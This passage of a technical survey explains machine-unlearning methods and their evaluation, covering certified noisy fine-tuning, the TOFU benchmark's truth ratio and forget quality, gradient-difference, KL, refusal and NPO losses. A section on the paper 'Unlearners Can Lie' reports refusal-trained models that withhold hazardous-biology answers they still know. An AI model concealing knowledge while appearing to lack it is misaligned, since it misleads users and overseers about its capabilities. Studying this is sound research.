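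Block and colleagues propose a stricter target. Among all the weights that minimise the loss on the retain set, they choose those with the lowest complexity, such as the smallest overall length. In the example, this sets weight 3 to zero, the same value it would have after training without record 3 from weights initialised at zero.

To find that point, they use a quantity that doesn't vanish. The gradient of the loss is a product of two factors, namely how the loss changes with the model's output and how the output changes with the weights. A perfect fit makes the first factor zero and leaves the second alone. Let f(θ, x) be the model's output on input x and let R be the measure of complexity. Block and colleagues look for a change v in the weights that solves

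$$\min_v\; R(\theta^*+v) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla f(\theta^*,x_i)\cdot v = 0 \;\text{ for every retained } x_i$$

The constraint keeps the outputs on retained examples the same, at least for small changes to the weights. In the example, it freezes every weight except the third, and minimising the length of the weight vector then sets the third to zero. Because the constraint is only accurate near θ*, the method adds a second penalty that limits the size of v.

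With a suitable penalty, this recovers the target exactly for linear models and for networks made of linear layers. For two-layer networks with a non-linear activation, where R counts the active neurons, the solution fits the retain set and uses no more active neurons than there are retained examples, but it may not be the simplest such network.

The experiments used small problems. In one, a shallow network learned a sine curve from correct points and some false points at a height of 1.5, which were the forget set. After 1,000 passes, the median of the largest deviation from the true curve was 0.84 for a practical version of the new method, 1.58 for descent on the correct points and about 1,700 for gradient ascent. A sine curve peaks at 1, so an error of 0.84 is still large. On a harder task with small colour photographs, accuracy on the retained data was hard to maintain with every method,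 including the new one.

The new target also changes the guarantee. Training a deep network need not end at the simplest solution, so a model that reaches Block and colleagues' target may still differ from the one the developer would have got by retraining.

### Why a single ascent step can still succeed

*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* proves that one step of ascent works on networks that also fit their data. This is compatible with the result above because the losses differ. Squared error reaches its minimum at a perfect fit, where its gradient is zero. The proof for ascent concerns the logistic and exponential losses, which approach zero as a classifier grows more confident but never reach it. The forgotten example therefore keeps a tiny gradient in a useful direction, and a large step can make up for its size. For example, if the margin (the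 model's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1) is 10, the exponential loss scales the gradient by e^(−10), or about 0.00005.

With these losses the weights keep growing during training, but their direction settles. In networks of the type studied, it approaches a solution, or at least a stationary point, of the problem

$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N(\theta,x_i)\ge 1 \;\text{ for every example } i$$

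where N is the network's output and y_i is the label. This is again a search for the smallest weights that fit the data, so the two papers have closely related targets. Unlearning should lead to a stationary point of the same problem with only the retained examples in it.

At a stationary point, the weights are a sum with one term for each example:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta N(\theta, x_i)$$

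with coefficients λ_i that are zero or positive. An ascent step on example l subtracts a multiple of that example's term. If the step size is chosen correctly, the step subtracts the term exactly, and what remains is a sum over the retained examples.

This remainder is close to a valid solution only if removing one term hardly disturbs the others, so the proof assumes that the inputs are nearly orthogonal. For m examples and n neurons, the inner product of any two inputs may be at most 0.01/(4mn), which is 0.00000025 when m and n are both 100. Random inputs of length 1 in d dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√d, so they would need about 16 trillion dimensions to meet this limit. Real images and sentences have far larger inner products. The assumption also excludes the correlations between forget and retain data that pushed ascent away from the retrained model in the experiments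 of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues.

The guarantee also requires that training has run long enough to come near a stationary point and that the step size suits the particular example. In a test with 10 points in 1,000 dimensions, step sizes far from the prescribed one gave clearly worse results. Meeting the success criterion is necessary for a network to resemble a retrained one, but it does not bound what an attacker could learn.

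### Noisy fine-tuning

A certificate for ordinary deep networks needs an argument that does not depend on a minimum of the loss. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) provides one for a method that limits how far the weights can move and adds noise at every step.

1. Take the trained weights as one long vector. If its length exceeds a limit C₀, shrink it to that length.
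2. Compute the gradient on a random batch of retained examples. If its length exceeds a limit C₁, shrink it to that length.
3. Take a descent step of size η with this clipped gradient. The step may also shrink all the weights a little (weight decay).
4. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 T times, then continue with ordinary training on the retain set, without clipping or noise.

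The guarantee follows from comparing two runs of the procedure on the same batches, one starting from the original model and one from a retrained model. The forget set affects only the starting point. After step 1 the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Each clipped gradient has length at most C₁, so each step adds at most 2ηC₁ to the gap. Over T steps, the noise has to hide a gap of up to G = 2C₀ + 2ηC₁T.

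Hiding a gap of size a under Gaussian noise uses up privacy in proportion to a²/σ². If every step hides an equal share G/T, the total is T × (G/T)²/σ² = G²/(Tσ²), so spreading the work over more steps allows less noise in each. Without weight decay, the theorem asks for

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,T}\,\bigl(C_0 + \eta\,C_1 T\bigr)^2$$

The noise per step is smallest at T = C₀/(ηC₁). Beyond that, the extra drift outweighs the benefit of more steps. Step 5 uses only retained data, so it can't weaken the guarantee.

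The noise in Descent-to-Delete depends on the smoothness constant M, and nobody can work out a useful value of M for a typical deep network. Clipping makes M unnecessary because two clipped gradients differ by at most 2C₁, whatever the shape of the loss, and the developer chooses C₁. Strong convexity is also unnecessary, because the argument doesn't rely on the loss bringing the two runs closer together.

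Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the training data with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Their network for small colour photographs had about 20,000 weights, and the one for handwritten digits had about 4,000. The photograph network's accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy steps. It then recovered during ordinary training and, within about one pass through the data (an epoch), overtook a network trained from scratch. The table gives the number of epochs needed to reach a given accuracy on the photographs.

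| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once, then training | Clipped, noisy steps, then training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The clipped version needed 44% fewer epochs than retraining to reach the 40% target and 23% fewer to reach the 50% target. The savings were even smaller in a more realistic test, in which a standard ResNet-18 network already trained on public images supplied the features and unlearning was applied only to three new layers on top. In that test, the method took 32 epochs to reach 60% accuracy on a task with 100 classes, and retraining took 34.

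### Why accuracy collapses in larger networks

As in Descent-to-Delete, the noise moves a model with d weights by about σ√d, which is 141σ per step for 20,000 weights and about 2,100σ for 4.4 million. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied the method of Koloskova and colleagues to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. The model's accuracy dropped from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary training. They also prove that the noise per step cannot fall below a certain level, however many steps are used, although this limit comes from the type of proof and a different analysis might allow less noise.

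They trace part of the problem to the guarantee itself. It covers every starting point within the limit C₀, and that includes a network with random weights. Call a run a failure if the final model misses some target accuracy. Then

$$\Pr[\text{failure from random weights}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{failure from the trained model}] + 2\delta$$

If 1% of runs that start from the trained model fail and ε = 1, at most about 2.7% of runs that start from random weights fail. The method could then train a good network from scratch in the same short time, so it can't be both accurate and much faster than the best way of retraining. Dolgova and Stich call this a tension because the argument depends on ε being small and on retraining being about as hard for a slightly lower success rate.

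The inequality also casts doubt on the savings in the table above, which come from runs at ε = 1. If the certificate holds, a network with random weights put through the same noisy steps would have learned almost as reliably in the same number of epochs, so the savings owe little to what the original network had learned. The settings that Koloskova and colleagues give for one run on the photographs also suggest this, since weight decay halved the weights at each of the 30 noisy steps, leaving less than a billionth of their original values.

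### Noise in one block at a time

Dolgova and Stich divide the weight space into k orthogonal blocks and run the noisy steps on each block in turn while the others stay frozen. Each block gets 1/k of the privacy budget, which on its own would multiply the noise variance by k. The clipping limits for one block are also smaller by a factor of about √k, which cancels this increase. The noise per weight therefore stays the same, but each step adds noise to only 1/k of the weights, so the total length of the noise falls by a factor of √k.

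They also replace the worst-case starting gap 2C₀ with an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained models. They train ten pairs of networks, one on the full data and one with examples removed and replaced, using the same random choices within each pair, and take a cautiously high value from the measured distances. The certificate is then valid only if this estimate is correct. If later evidence doubles the estimate, the same run still has a certificate, but with four times the privacy loss in the measure that the proof uses. The estimate requires twenty training runs, so the method saves computation only if the developer reuses one estimate for many deletion requests.

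In a fully connected network with 4.36 million weights for handwritten digits, they deleted every example of the digit 5. Retraining gave 89.3% test accuracy (it can't reach 100% because the test still contains fives). At ε = 75, the original noisy method ended at 14.2% and the block version at 88.1%, with both using the estimated gap. On ViT-Tiny, with two blocks and a random tenth of the data deleted, the block version gave these results:

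| ε | Lowest accuracy during the noisy steps | Accuracy after ordinary training | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.8% | 88.5% | 10¹³ |
| 50 | 37.6% | 89.7% | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 70 | 51.6% | 90.1% | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 90 | 57.6% | 90.5% | 10³⁹ |

The last column is the factor by which an outcome may be more likely after unlearning than after retraining. At ε = 30, something that happens in one of ten trillion retrained models could happen in every unlearned one, so such a certificate rules out almost nothing. The inequality for random weights is also no longer an obstacle, because the bound on failure is then far above 1. For ResNet-18 the budget was about 165,000, so e^ε has more than 70,000 digits. The evidence of forgetting in these tests therefore comes from measurements, such as attacks that try to recognise deleted examples, as it does for methods without a proof.

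In the two papers, the largest networks with noisy steps applied to every weight are ViT-Tiny, with just under 6 million weights, and ResNet-18, with about 11 million. The Llama model that Jia and colleagues used for unlearning without a guarantee has more than 600 times as many weights as ResNet-18.

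## Losses that forget and retain at once

These certificates don't cover large language models, so researchers choose a loss, train the model on it briefly and test the result. Most such losses combine a forget term, which makes the model worse on the forget set or trains it to give a different answer there, with a retain term, which protects its performance on everything else. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested three losses of this kind alongside plain gradient ascent and released the benchmark that researchers still use to compare new methods.

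### Invented authors

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) consists of 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote the pairs from attributes that Maini and colleagues fixed for each author, such as place and year of birth, genre and the parents' professions. In an early version without fixed attributes, most authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often used words like "echoes", "whispers" and "shadows". A model that had learned the same patterns in training could have guessed some of the answers.

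The developer first fine-tunes a language model on all 4,000 pairs. The model then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people, with 40, 200 or 400 questions). Fine-tuning teaches the facts thoroughly. It raised the ROUGE-L recall of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, from 0.36 to 0.98. ROUGE-L recall measures how much of the reference answer appears, in the same order, in the model's answer. The starting score isn't zero, probably because the answers repeat much of the questions' wording.

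The invented facts in TOFU make a clean test of unlearning because the model can only have learned them from the fine-tuning data. Nobody knows how many documents in a web-sized training set mention a given real person, so a model that still answers questions about that person after unlearning may have learned the answers from somewhere else. However, TOFU only covers facts from a short and recent fine-tuning run. Maini and colleagues accept this as a limitation, since facts from the original training may behave differently.

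### The truth ratio

A low probability for the correct answer is weak evidence of forgetting, because two models that never saw an author can give the same answer quite different probabilities. Maini and colleagues therefore compare the correct answer with wrong ones. For each question q, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase ã of the correct answer and five false answers â with the same sentence structure. The truth ratio is

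$$R = \frac{\tfrac15\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. The paraphrase replaces the original answer because fine-tuning made that exact wording unusually probable.

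One question is about the genre that the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The paraphrased answer ends in "Historical Fiction", and a false one ends in "Romance". Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the paraphrase an average probability of 0.60 per token and the five false answers 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15. The false answers average 0.20, so R = 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. A retrained model might give the paraphrase 0.40 and the false answers 0.40 on average, so R = 1. It has learned what an answer to such a question looks like, but not which genre is right.

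*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) tested how well twelve such measures detect knowledge, using 30 models trained on the facts to be forgotten, in various formats, and 30 comparable models trained without them. The truth ratio separated the two groups best, ranking a model with the knowledge above one without it about 95% of the time. It was much less reliable after further training, because unlearned models that appeared to lack the facts by this measure often regained them faster than a retrained model learned them.

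### Model utility and forget quality

Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which come from applying three measures to three sets of questions. The measures are the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE-L recall and the truth ratio, which Maini and colleagues convert to max(0, 1 − R) so that higher is better. The questions cover the invented authors the model should retain, real authors and general facts about the world. One low score can pull the harmonic mean down. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.31.

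Forget quality compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. Each model produces one truth ratio for every question in the forget set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the two collections of ratios and finds the largest difference D between their cumulative distributions. If 70% of one model's ratios lie below 0.5 but only 50% of the other's do, then D is at least 0.2. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. For two collections of n ratios it is approximately

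$$p = 2e^{-nD^2}$$

A high p-value is good here, and researchers usually count p > 0.05 as a pass. Maini and colleagues checked the test on models whose training data they knew. Comparing models fine-tuned on 90%, 95% and 99% of the authors gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 on authors that none of them had seen. The p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared the model fine-tuned on everything with one retrained without 10% of the authors.

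The formula also shows that p-values for forget sets of different sizes aren't comparable. A difference of D = 0.2 gives p = 0.40 on the 40 questions of the 1% set, but p = 0.0000002 on the 400 questions of the 10% set. A method passes on the small set if D is below about 0.30, but on the large set D must be below about 0.10. A method may therefore pass on the 1% set only because 40 questions are too few to reveal a difference.

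A model that outputs nonsense can also pass this test. If it gives every answer the same tiny probability, its truth ratio is near 1, much like that of a model never trained on the author profiles. Maini and colleagues point this out and use model utility to detect such cases.

### Three ways to write the loss

Write L_f for the average training loss on the forget set and L_r for the loss on the retain set. *Gradient difference*, which Bo Liu, Qiang Liu and Peter Stone proposed in 2022, adds ordinary training on retained data to gradient ascent:

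$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L_f(\theta) + L_r(\theta)$$

Minimising the retain-set loss minus the forget-set loss raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on the retain set low, which protects the correct answers to the retained questions. Maini and colleagues pair each forget example with one randomly chosen retain example, so the amount of computation depends on the size of the forget set, not the whole dataset.

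However, L_r is close to zero after fine-tuning and has hardly any gradient, so the retain term only starts to counteract ascent once ascent has damaged the retained answers. The forget term still has no lower bound.

*KL minimisation* has the same forget term but protects the predictions of the original model instead of the correct answers:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = -L_f(\theta) + \operatorname{mean}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_\theta\bigr)$$

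The mean runs over the token positions in retained examples. The gradient of the KL term with respect to each token's logit is the token's current probability minus its original one. If the original model gave the correct next word a probability of 0.7, ordinary training would push it towards 1, but the KL term holds it at 0.7 and also preserves the probabilities of the alternatives. The two models are identical at the first step, so the gradient of this term is zero and the step is plain gradient ascent. The original model also learned from the forget set, so the KL term preserves any effect that the forget set had on the model's answers to retained examples.

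The idea came from image classification. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji et al., 2023) introduced SCRUB, which uses the original classifier as a teacher and a copy of it as a student. Some passes through the data increase the KL divergence between student and teacher on the forget set. Other passes reduce it on the retain set, where the student also trains on the correct labels. For privacy requests, an extra step goes back to an earlier checkpoint whose error on the forgotten images is close to that expected on similar images the model never saw, because an unusually high error would reveal which images it had forgotten.

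The third loss in TOFU replaces ascent altogether. Maini and colleagues call it preference optimisation, but it consists of two ordinary training losses:

$$L_{\text{idk}} = L_r(\theta) + L^{\text{idk}}_f(\theta)$$

Here the second term is the loss on the forget questions, with each answer replaced by a refusal such as "I do not know the answer", drawn from a list of 100. Neither term can fall below zero, so the loss cannot decrease without limit as it can in gradient ascent. The refusals also keep the model's replies about forgotten authors fluent.

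Training on refusals mainly changes how a reply begins. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the probability of the first falls from 0.9 to 0.001 because the model is now more likely to start a refusal. The geometric mean of the token probabilities then falls by about half. The false answers start with the same words, so theirs falls by about half too, and the truth ratio does not change. The model still gives the correct genre a higher probability than the wrong ones if it reaches that point in the answer.

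### The results in 2024

Maini and colleagues ran the three losses and plain gradient ascent for five passes over the forget set, on Llama-2-7B and on Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft. On the 1% set, forget quality was below 0.001 for every Phi model and at most 0.01 for every Llama model. Utility hardly changed. Five passes over 40 questions are only about six batches, but no method reached a forget quality of 0.05 on Phi even with twice as many passes.

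On the larger sets, several models reached high forget quality but lost much of their utility. Some produced gibberish after two passes, even with retained data in the loss. For example, after KL minimisation, Llama answered a question about a forgotten author's future plans with a few plausible words and then repeated "running". Gradient difference did better than plain ascent, so the retain term helped.

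The damage was greatest for questions that resembled the forgotten ones. When Maini and colleagues applied gradient difference to the 5% set, Llama's ROUGE-L recall fell sharply on the retained invented authors, fell less on real authors, and stayed about the same on world facts. With both gradient difference and the refusal loss, utility first collapsed while forget quality rose, then utility recovered while forget quality fell again, as one would expect if the retain term has little effect until utility has already dropped.

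### The scores since then

By 2026, new losses and more tuning had changed the results on the small forget set. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods, all with a retain term, on three Llama models. On the 1% set, most methods passed for the two smaller models, which have 1 and 3 billion weights. On the 10% set, only Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), whose forget term levels off, and Koh and colleagues' own method, entropy-guided token weighting (ETW), passed.

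ETW still does gradient ascent, but it weights each token of an answer to be forgotten in proportion to the entropy of the model's prediction at that position. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. It tends to be low for words that merely complete the grammar and high for the names and facts that matter.

The table gives forget quality for the smallest and largest of the three models, which have 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The first method in each group adds a retain term to the ordinary ascent loss, so it is a form of gradient difference. The last column gives the relative loss of utility on the 10% set.

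| Model | Method | 1% set | 5% set | 10% set | Utility lost, 10% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Ascent with retain term | 0.58 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | NPO | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | ETW | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 3.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Ascent with retain term | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.0000007 | 1.3% |
| Llama 2, 7B | NPO | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 6.3% |
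| Llama 2, 7B | ETW | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 1.8% |

Gradient ascent with a retain term no longer ruins Llama 2 7B, the larger model from the 2024 tests, but the result is still easy to tell apart from a retrained model on the 10% set. The scores in the table are also somewhat inflated, because Koh and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same forget quality and utility measures that they report.

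A model can pass the forget quality test above and still differ from the retrained model. Koh and colleagues measured the probability that the 1B model gives to the tokens that carry the actual facts. This probability was 0.96 before unlearning 10% of the authors and 0.42 in the retrained model. The model unlearned with NPO passed the test but still gave these tokens 0.57, while the one unlearned with ETW gave them 0.42, the same as the retrained model.

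Dorna and colleagues found that the older losses forget either far more or far less than the retrained model. They gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on the 10% set and scored the results from 0 to 1. A higher forgetting score means that less knowledge is left. The retrained model scored 0.31, gradient difference 0.97 and the refusal loss 0.08. On a separate privacy score, based on attacks designed to detect whether a model was trained on a given text, the retrained model scored 1.00, gradient difference 0.003 and the refusal loss 0.17.

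Results also vary between runs. *H2DF*, a method paper from October 2026, repeated its TOFU tests with three random seeds. It reports that gradient difference was stable across them, while plain ascent varied much more and in one run raised the loss on both the retained data and the forget set.

### When the two gradients conflict

Write g_r and g_f for the gradients of L_r and L_f. A step of gradient difference with adjustable weights is

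$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\bigl[c\,g_r - (1-c)\,g_f\bigr]$$

With c = 1 this is descent on the retain set, with c = 0 it is gradient ascent, and with c = ½ it is the loss in TOFU. For a small step, the retain loss changes by about

$$-\eta\,\bigl[c\,\lVert g_r\rVert^2 - (1-c)\,g_r\!\cdot g_f\bigr]$$

The retain loss therefore rises whenever (1 − c) g_r·g_f is larger than c‖g_r‖². This happens easily because forget and retain examples resemble each other, so their gradients usually point in somewhat similar directions, and because g_f is much longer than g_r once ascent has started.

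Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, fix the problem by scaling both gradients to length 1 before subtracting them. They call the method normalised gradient difference, or NGDiff. Its update direction is

$$g = \frac{g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert} - \frac{g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert}$$

which is the same as choosing c = ‖g_f‖/(‖g_r‖ + ‖g_f‖) afresh at every step, apart from the overall length. If φ is the angle between the two gradients, then g_r·g = ‖g_r‖(1 − cos φ), which is never negative, and g_f·g = −‖g_f‖(1 − cos φ), which is never positive. A small enough step therefore lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction. In that case g is zero, since no step could do both.

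*Gradient projection* solves the same problem differently. It removes from g_f the part that lies along g_r, so that the ascent step has no first-order effect on the retain loss. When the gradients conflict, the combined direction is

$$g = g_r - \Bigl(g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r\Bigr)$$

To compare these rules, suppose g_r has length 1, g_f has length 10, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. The table gives the rate at which each loss changes per unit of distance the weights move.

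| Rule | Retain loss | Forget loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | +0.30 | +10.0 |
| Gradient difference, c = ½ | +0.21 | +10.0 |
| Gradient projection | −0.10 | +9.2 |
| NGDiff | −0.59 | +5.9 |

In this example, the retain term in plain gradient difference removes only about a third of the damage. Projection avoids the damage entirely with very little loss of forgetting, while NGDiff forgets less than projection but clearly improves performance on the retained data. NGDiff is weak when the model fits the retain set almost perfectly, because g_r is then tiny and may be mostly noise from the choice of batch, but scaling gives it the same weight as g_f.

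The argument only holds for small steps, so Bu and colleagues also adjust the step size automatically. Every ten steps, they measure the retain loss at the current weights and a short distance forwards and backwards along the update direction. They fit a parabola through the three values and set the step size so that the next step lands at the parabola's lowest point. For Phi-1.5, this raised ROUGE-L recall on retained questions from 0.61 to 0.75.

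The table compares the ROUGE-L recall of NGDiff and fixed weights on TOFU's 10% set for two models. Both scored 1.00 on forgotten and retained questions before unlearning.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, forgotten | Llama-2-7B, retained | Mistral-7B, forgotten | Mistral-7B, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| c = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
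| NGDiff | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The same fixed weight made Llama lose most of its retained answers but barely changed Mistral, while NGDiff worked on both. NGDiff's advantage disappeared on Falcon-1B, where it and a fixed weight of 0.9 both kept a recall of 0.43 on retained questions, and the fixed weight produced nearly as much forgetting.

These figures measure how well a method suppresses answers, and Bu and colleagues report no forget quality. A recall near zero is suspicious because Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 in the tests by Maini and colleagues before it was trained on the invented authors. The two papers prompt the models somewhat differently, but a model that shares almost no words with the reference answer is probably further from the retrained model than one that guesses.

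### Looking for places where the gradients agree

Projection and NGDiff correct a conflict after it has occurred. In 2025, Patel and Qiu, in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, proposed a loss that moves the model towards weights where there is less conflict. In their notation, the forget loss F is something to minimise, such as the negated training loss on the forget set. Each update first takes a trial step of size α down the retain loss, and then measures the forget loss at the point it has reached:

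$$\min_\theta\; L_r(\theta) + F\bigl(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_r(\theta)\bigr)$$

For a small α, the second term is approximately F(θ) − α∇F·∇L_r. Minimising it therefore also increases the dot product of the two gradients, which is large when a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. This doesn't require computing a projection.

The new loss was tested on image classifiers that had to forget a random 10% or 50% of their training photographs. The evaluation averaged the gaps from a retrained model on four measures: accuracy on forgotten, retained and new images, and the success of an attack that guesses which images were in the training data. With ten classes and 10% of the photographs to forget, the new loss had an average gap of 0.89 percentage points, against 1.62 for Scissor Hands, which uses explicit projection, and 4.42 for gradient ascent. The new loss came closest to retraining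 in three of the four settings. The exception was forgetting half the photographs with ten classes, where SalUn had a gap of 2.18 against 2.62 for the new loss. With 100 classes and half the photographs to forget, the new loss had a gap of 8.07, so reducing the conflict between the gradients still left the model well short of retraining.

Researchers have since applied projection to TOFU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports higher forget quality than competing methods on the 1% and 5% sets, using the two base models from the 2024 tests. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) handles deletion requests that arrive one after another. Because a later request may bring back what an earlier one removed, the paper computes forget quality after the last request, over all the authors forgotten so far.

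### Which data to retain

All these losses need a retain set, and TOFU supplies the exact one. In practice, a company may not know which of its documents taught the model something, and it cannot include the whole training set in an unlearning run. *GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo et al., 2026) studies how to choose the forget and retain sets when a request comes with only a few examples of the unwanted output.

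1. Compute the average gradient of the loss on these examples. This is the forget direction.
2. Among all the training examples, find those whose gradients are most similar to the forget direction, and pick a small group whose gradients add up to roughly the same direction. This is the forget set.
3. Take the gradient of each remaining example and remove the part that lies along the forget direction.
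4. Sort the remaining examples into clusters by what is left of their gradients, and pick a few representative examples from each cluster. This is the retain set.

Bushipaka and colleagues compared this with two simpler rules. One fills the retain set with the examples whose text is least similar to the forget set, and the other with those whose gradients point most strongly the opposite way. They hid 100 Harry Potter passages among about 15,000 general instructions, and 200 questions about hazardous biology among 20,000 medical ones. After unlearning with gradient difference, Llama 3.1 8B had an average utility of 0.46 with the GRACE sets, 0.30 with opposite gradients and 0.21 with dissimilar text. (Utility here is a harmonic mean of three scores on held-out questions, not TOFU's measure.)

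This may be because dissimilar text protects the parts of the model least at risk. On TOFU, gradient difference did the most damage to the questions closest to the forgotten ones. The benefit depended heavily on the loss, though. With the other three losses Bushipaka and colleagues tested on Llama, the gains were smaller than the variation between runs, and with NPO the dissimilar text did slightly better. Unlearning quality hardly depended on the selection rule, even though GRACE had found fewer than half of the Harry Potter passages.

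Removing the forget direction from the retained gradients in step 3 is another way to handle gradient conflict. With one loss, skipping this step made forgetting somewhat weaker and utility slightly higher, as expected if the model learns part of what it is supposed to forget from some retained examples.

### What a refusal shows

A model retrained without an author's data will usually guess when asked about that author, because it has had no special training to refuse, although a user may prefer a refusal. A model that answers questions about most invented authors but refuses for a few therefore reveals which ones it was asked to forget.

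Refusals also spread to the retained questions, which have the same form. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports that, on Llama-3.1-8B, a refusal loss with a KL retain term left the model with a utility of 73.7% after forgetting 1% of the TOFU authors, but 0% after 5% and 21.7% after 10%. A retain term that instead rewards the model for preferring the original answer to a refusal on retained questions gave utilities of 77.7%, 72.7% and 72.7%.

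A refusal is also poor evidence that the knowledge has gone. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unlearners Can Lie* using WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. A model with no knowledge of the subject should score about 25%. After refusal training, the model often declined to answer open-ended versions of the questions, but its multiple-choice accuracy stayed high, so the training had taught it to withhold the answers.

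They then applied the same refusal training to a model already treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. RMU had already lowered the model's accuracy, and with the refusal training added, it refused 63% of the open questions. When asked again after refusing, it refused only 41% of the time, so it refused 26% of the questions both times. Its second answer may be wrong, since RMU had removed much of its ability to answer, but the user can't tell.

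Models unlearned with ascent-based losses failed in a different way. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" to the multiple-choice questions as a fifth option, always last, and these models chose it very often. They chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the position of the extra option varied at random, an NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the weather remark 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random guessing. Ascent had lowered the probabilities of the first four letters so far that the fifth became the most likely choice.

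Gu and colleagues count a plausible invented answer as dishonest, even though the retrained model would probably give one. Their method, ReVa, starts from a model already unlearned with RMU and adjusts its internal activity on the forget set to resemble its activity when it refuses a question. The resulting model refused 61% of the open questions, and 45% of them both times. It was no better at recognising its own ignorance in multiple-choice form, where it chose "I don't know" only 7% of the time.

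## Forget losses that level off

A retain term can limit gradient ascent but can't make it stop. A second approach changes the forget term so that its gradient shrinks as the model forgets. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is the best-known loss of this kind.

### Dropping the preferred answer

NPO comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on people's judgements. Each DPO example has a question x, an answer y_w that people preferred and an answer y_l that they rejected. Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Let π_ref(y|x) be the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*. DPO minimises the average of

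$$-\frac1\beta\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is a positive constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the reference model, and also when the rejected answer loses it.

An unlearning request supplies only rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore delete the term with y_w and double the loss. With r = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), this leaves

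$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac2\beta\log\sigma(-\beta\log r) = \frac2\beta\log\bigl(1+r^{\beta}\bigr)$$

averaged over the forget set. The ratio r is 1 at the start and approaches 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so the loss can't fall below zero.

Gradient ascent is a limiting case. For small β, expanding the logarithm gives

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2\log 2}{\beta} + \log r + \frac{\beta}{4}(\log r)^2 + \dots$$

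The first term is a constant, and log r equals the ascent loss, log π_θ, plus another constant. The remaining terms vanish as β goes to 0, so NPO approaches gradient ascent.

For larger β, differentiating the loss with respect to log π_θ gives the weight that NPO puts on the ascent gradient:

$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta} = \frac{2\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{ref}^\beta}$$

| Fall in the answer's probability | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
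|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tenfold | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| A hundredfold | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

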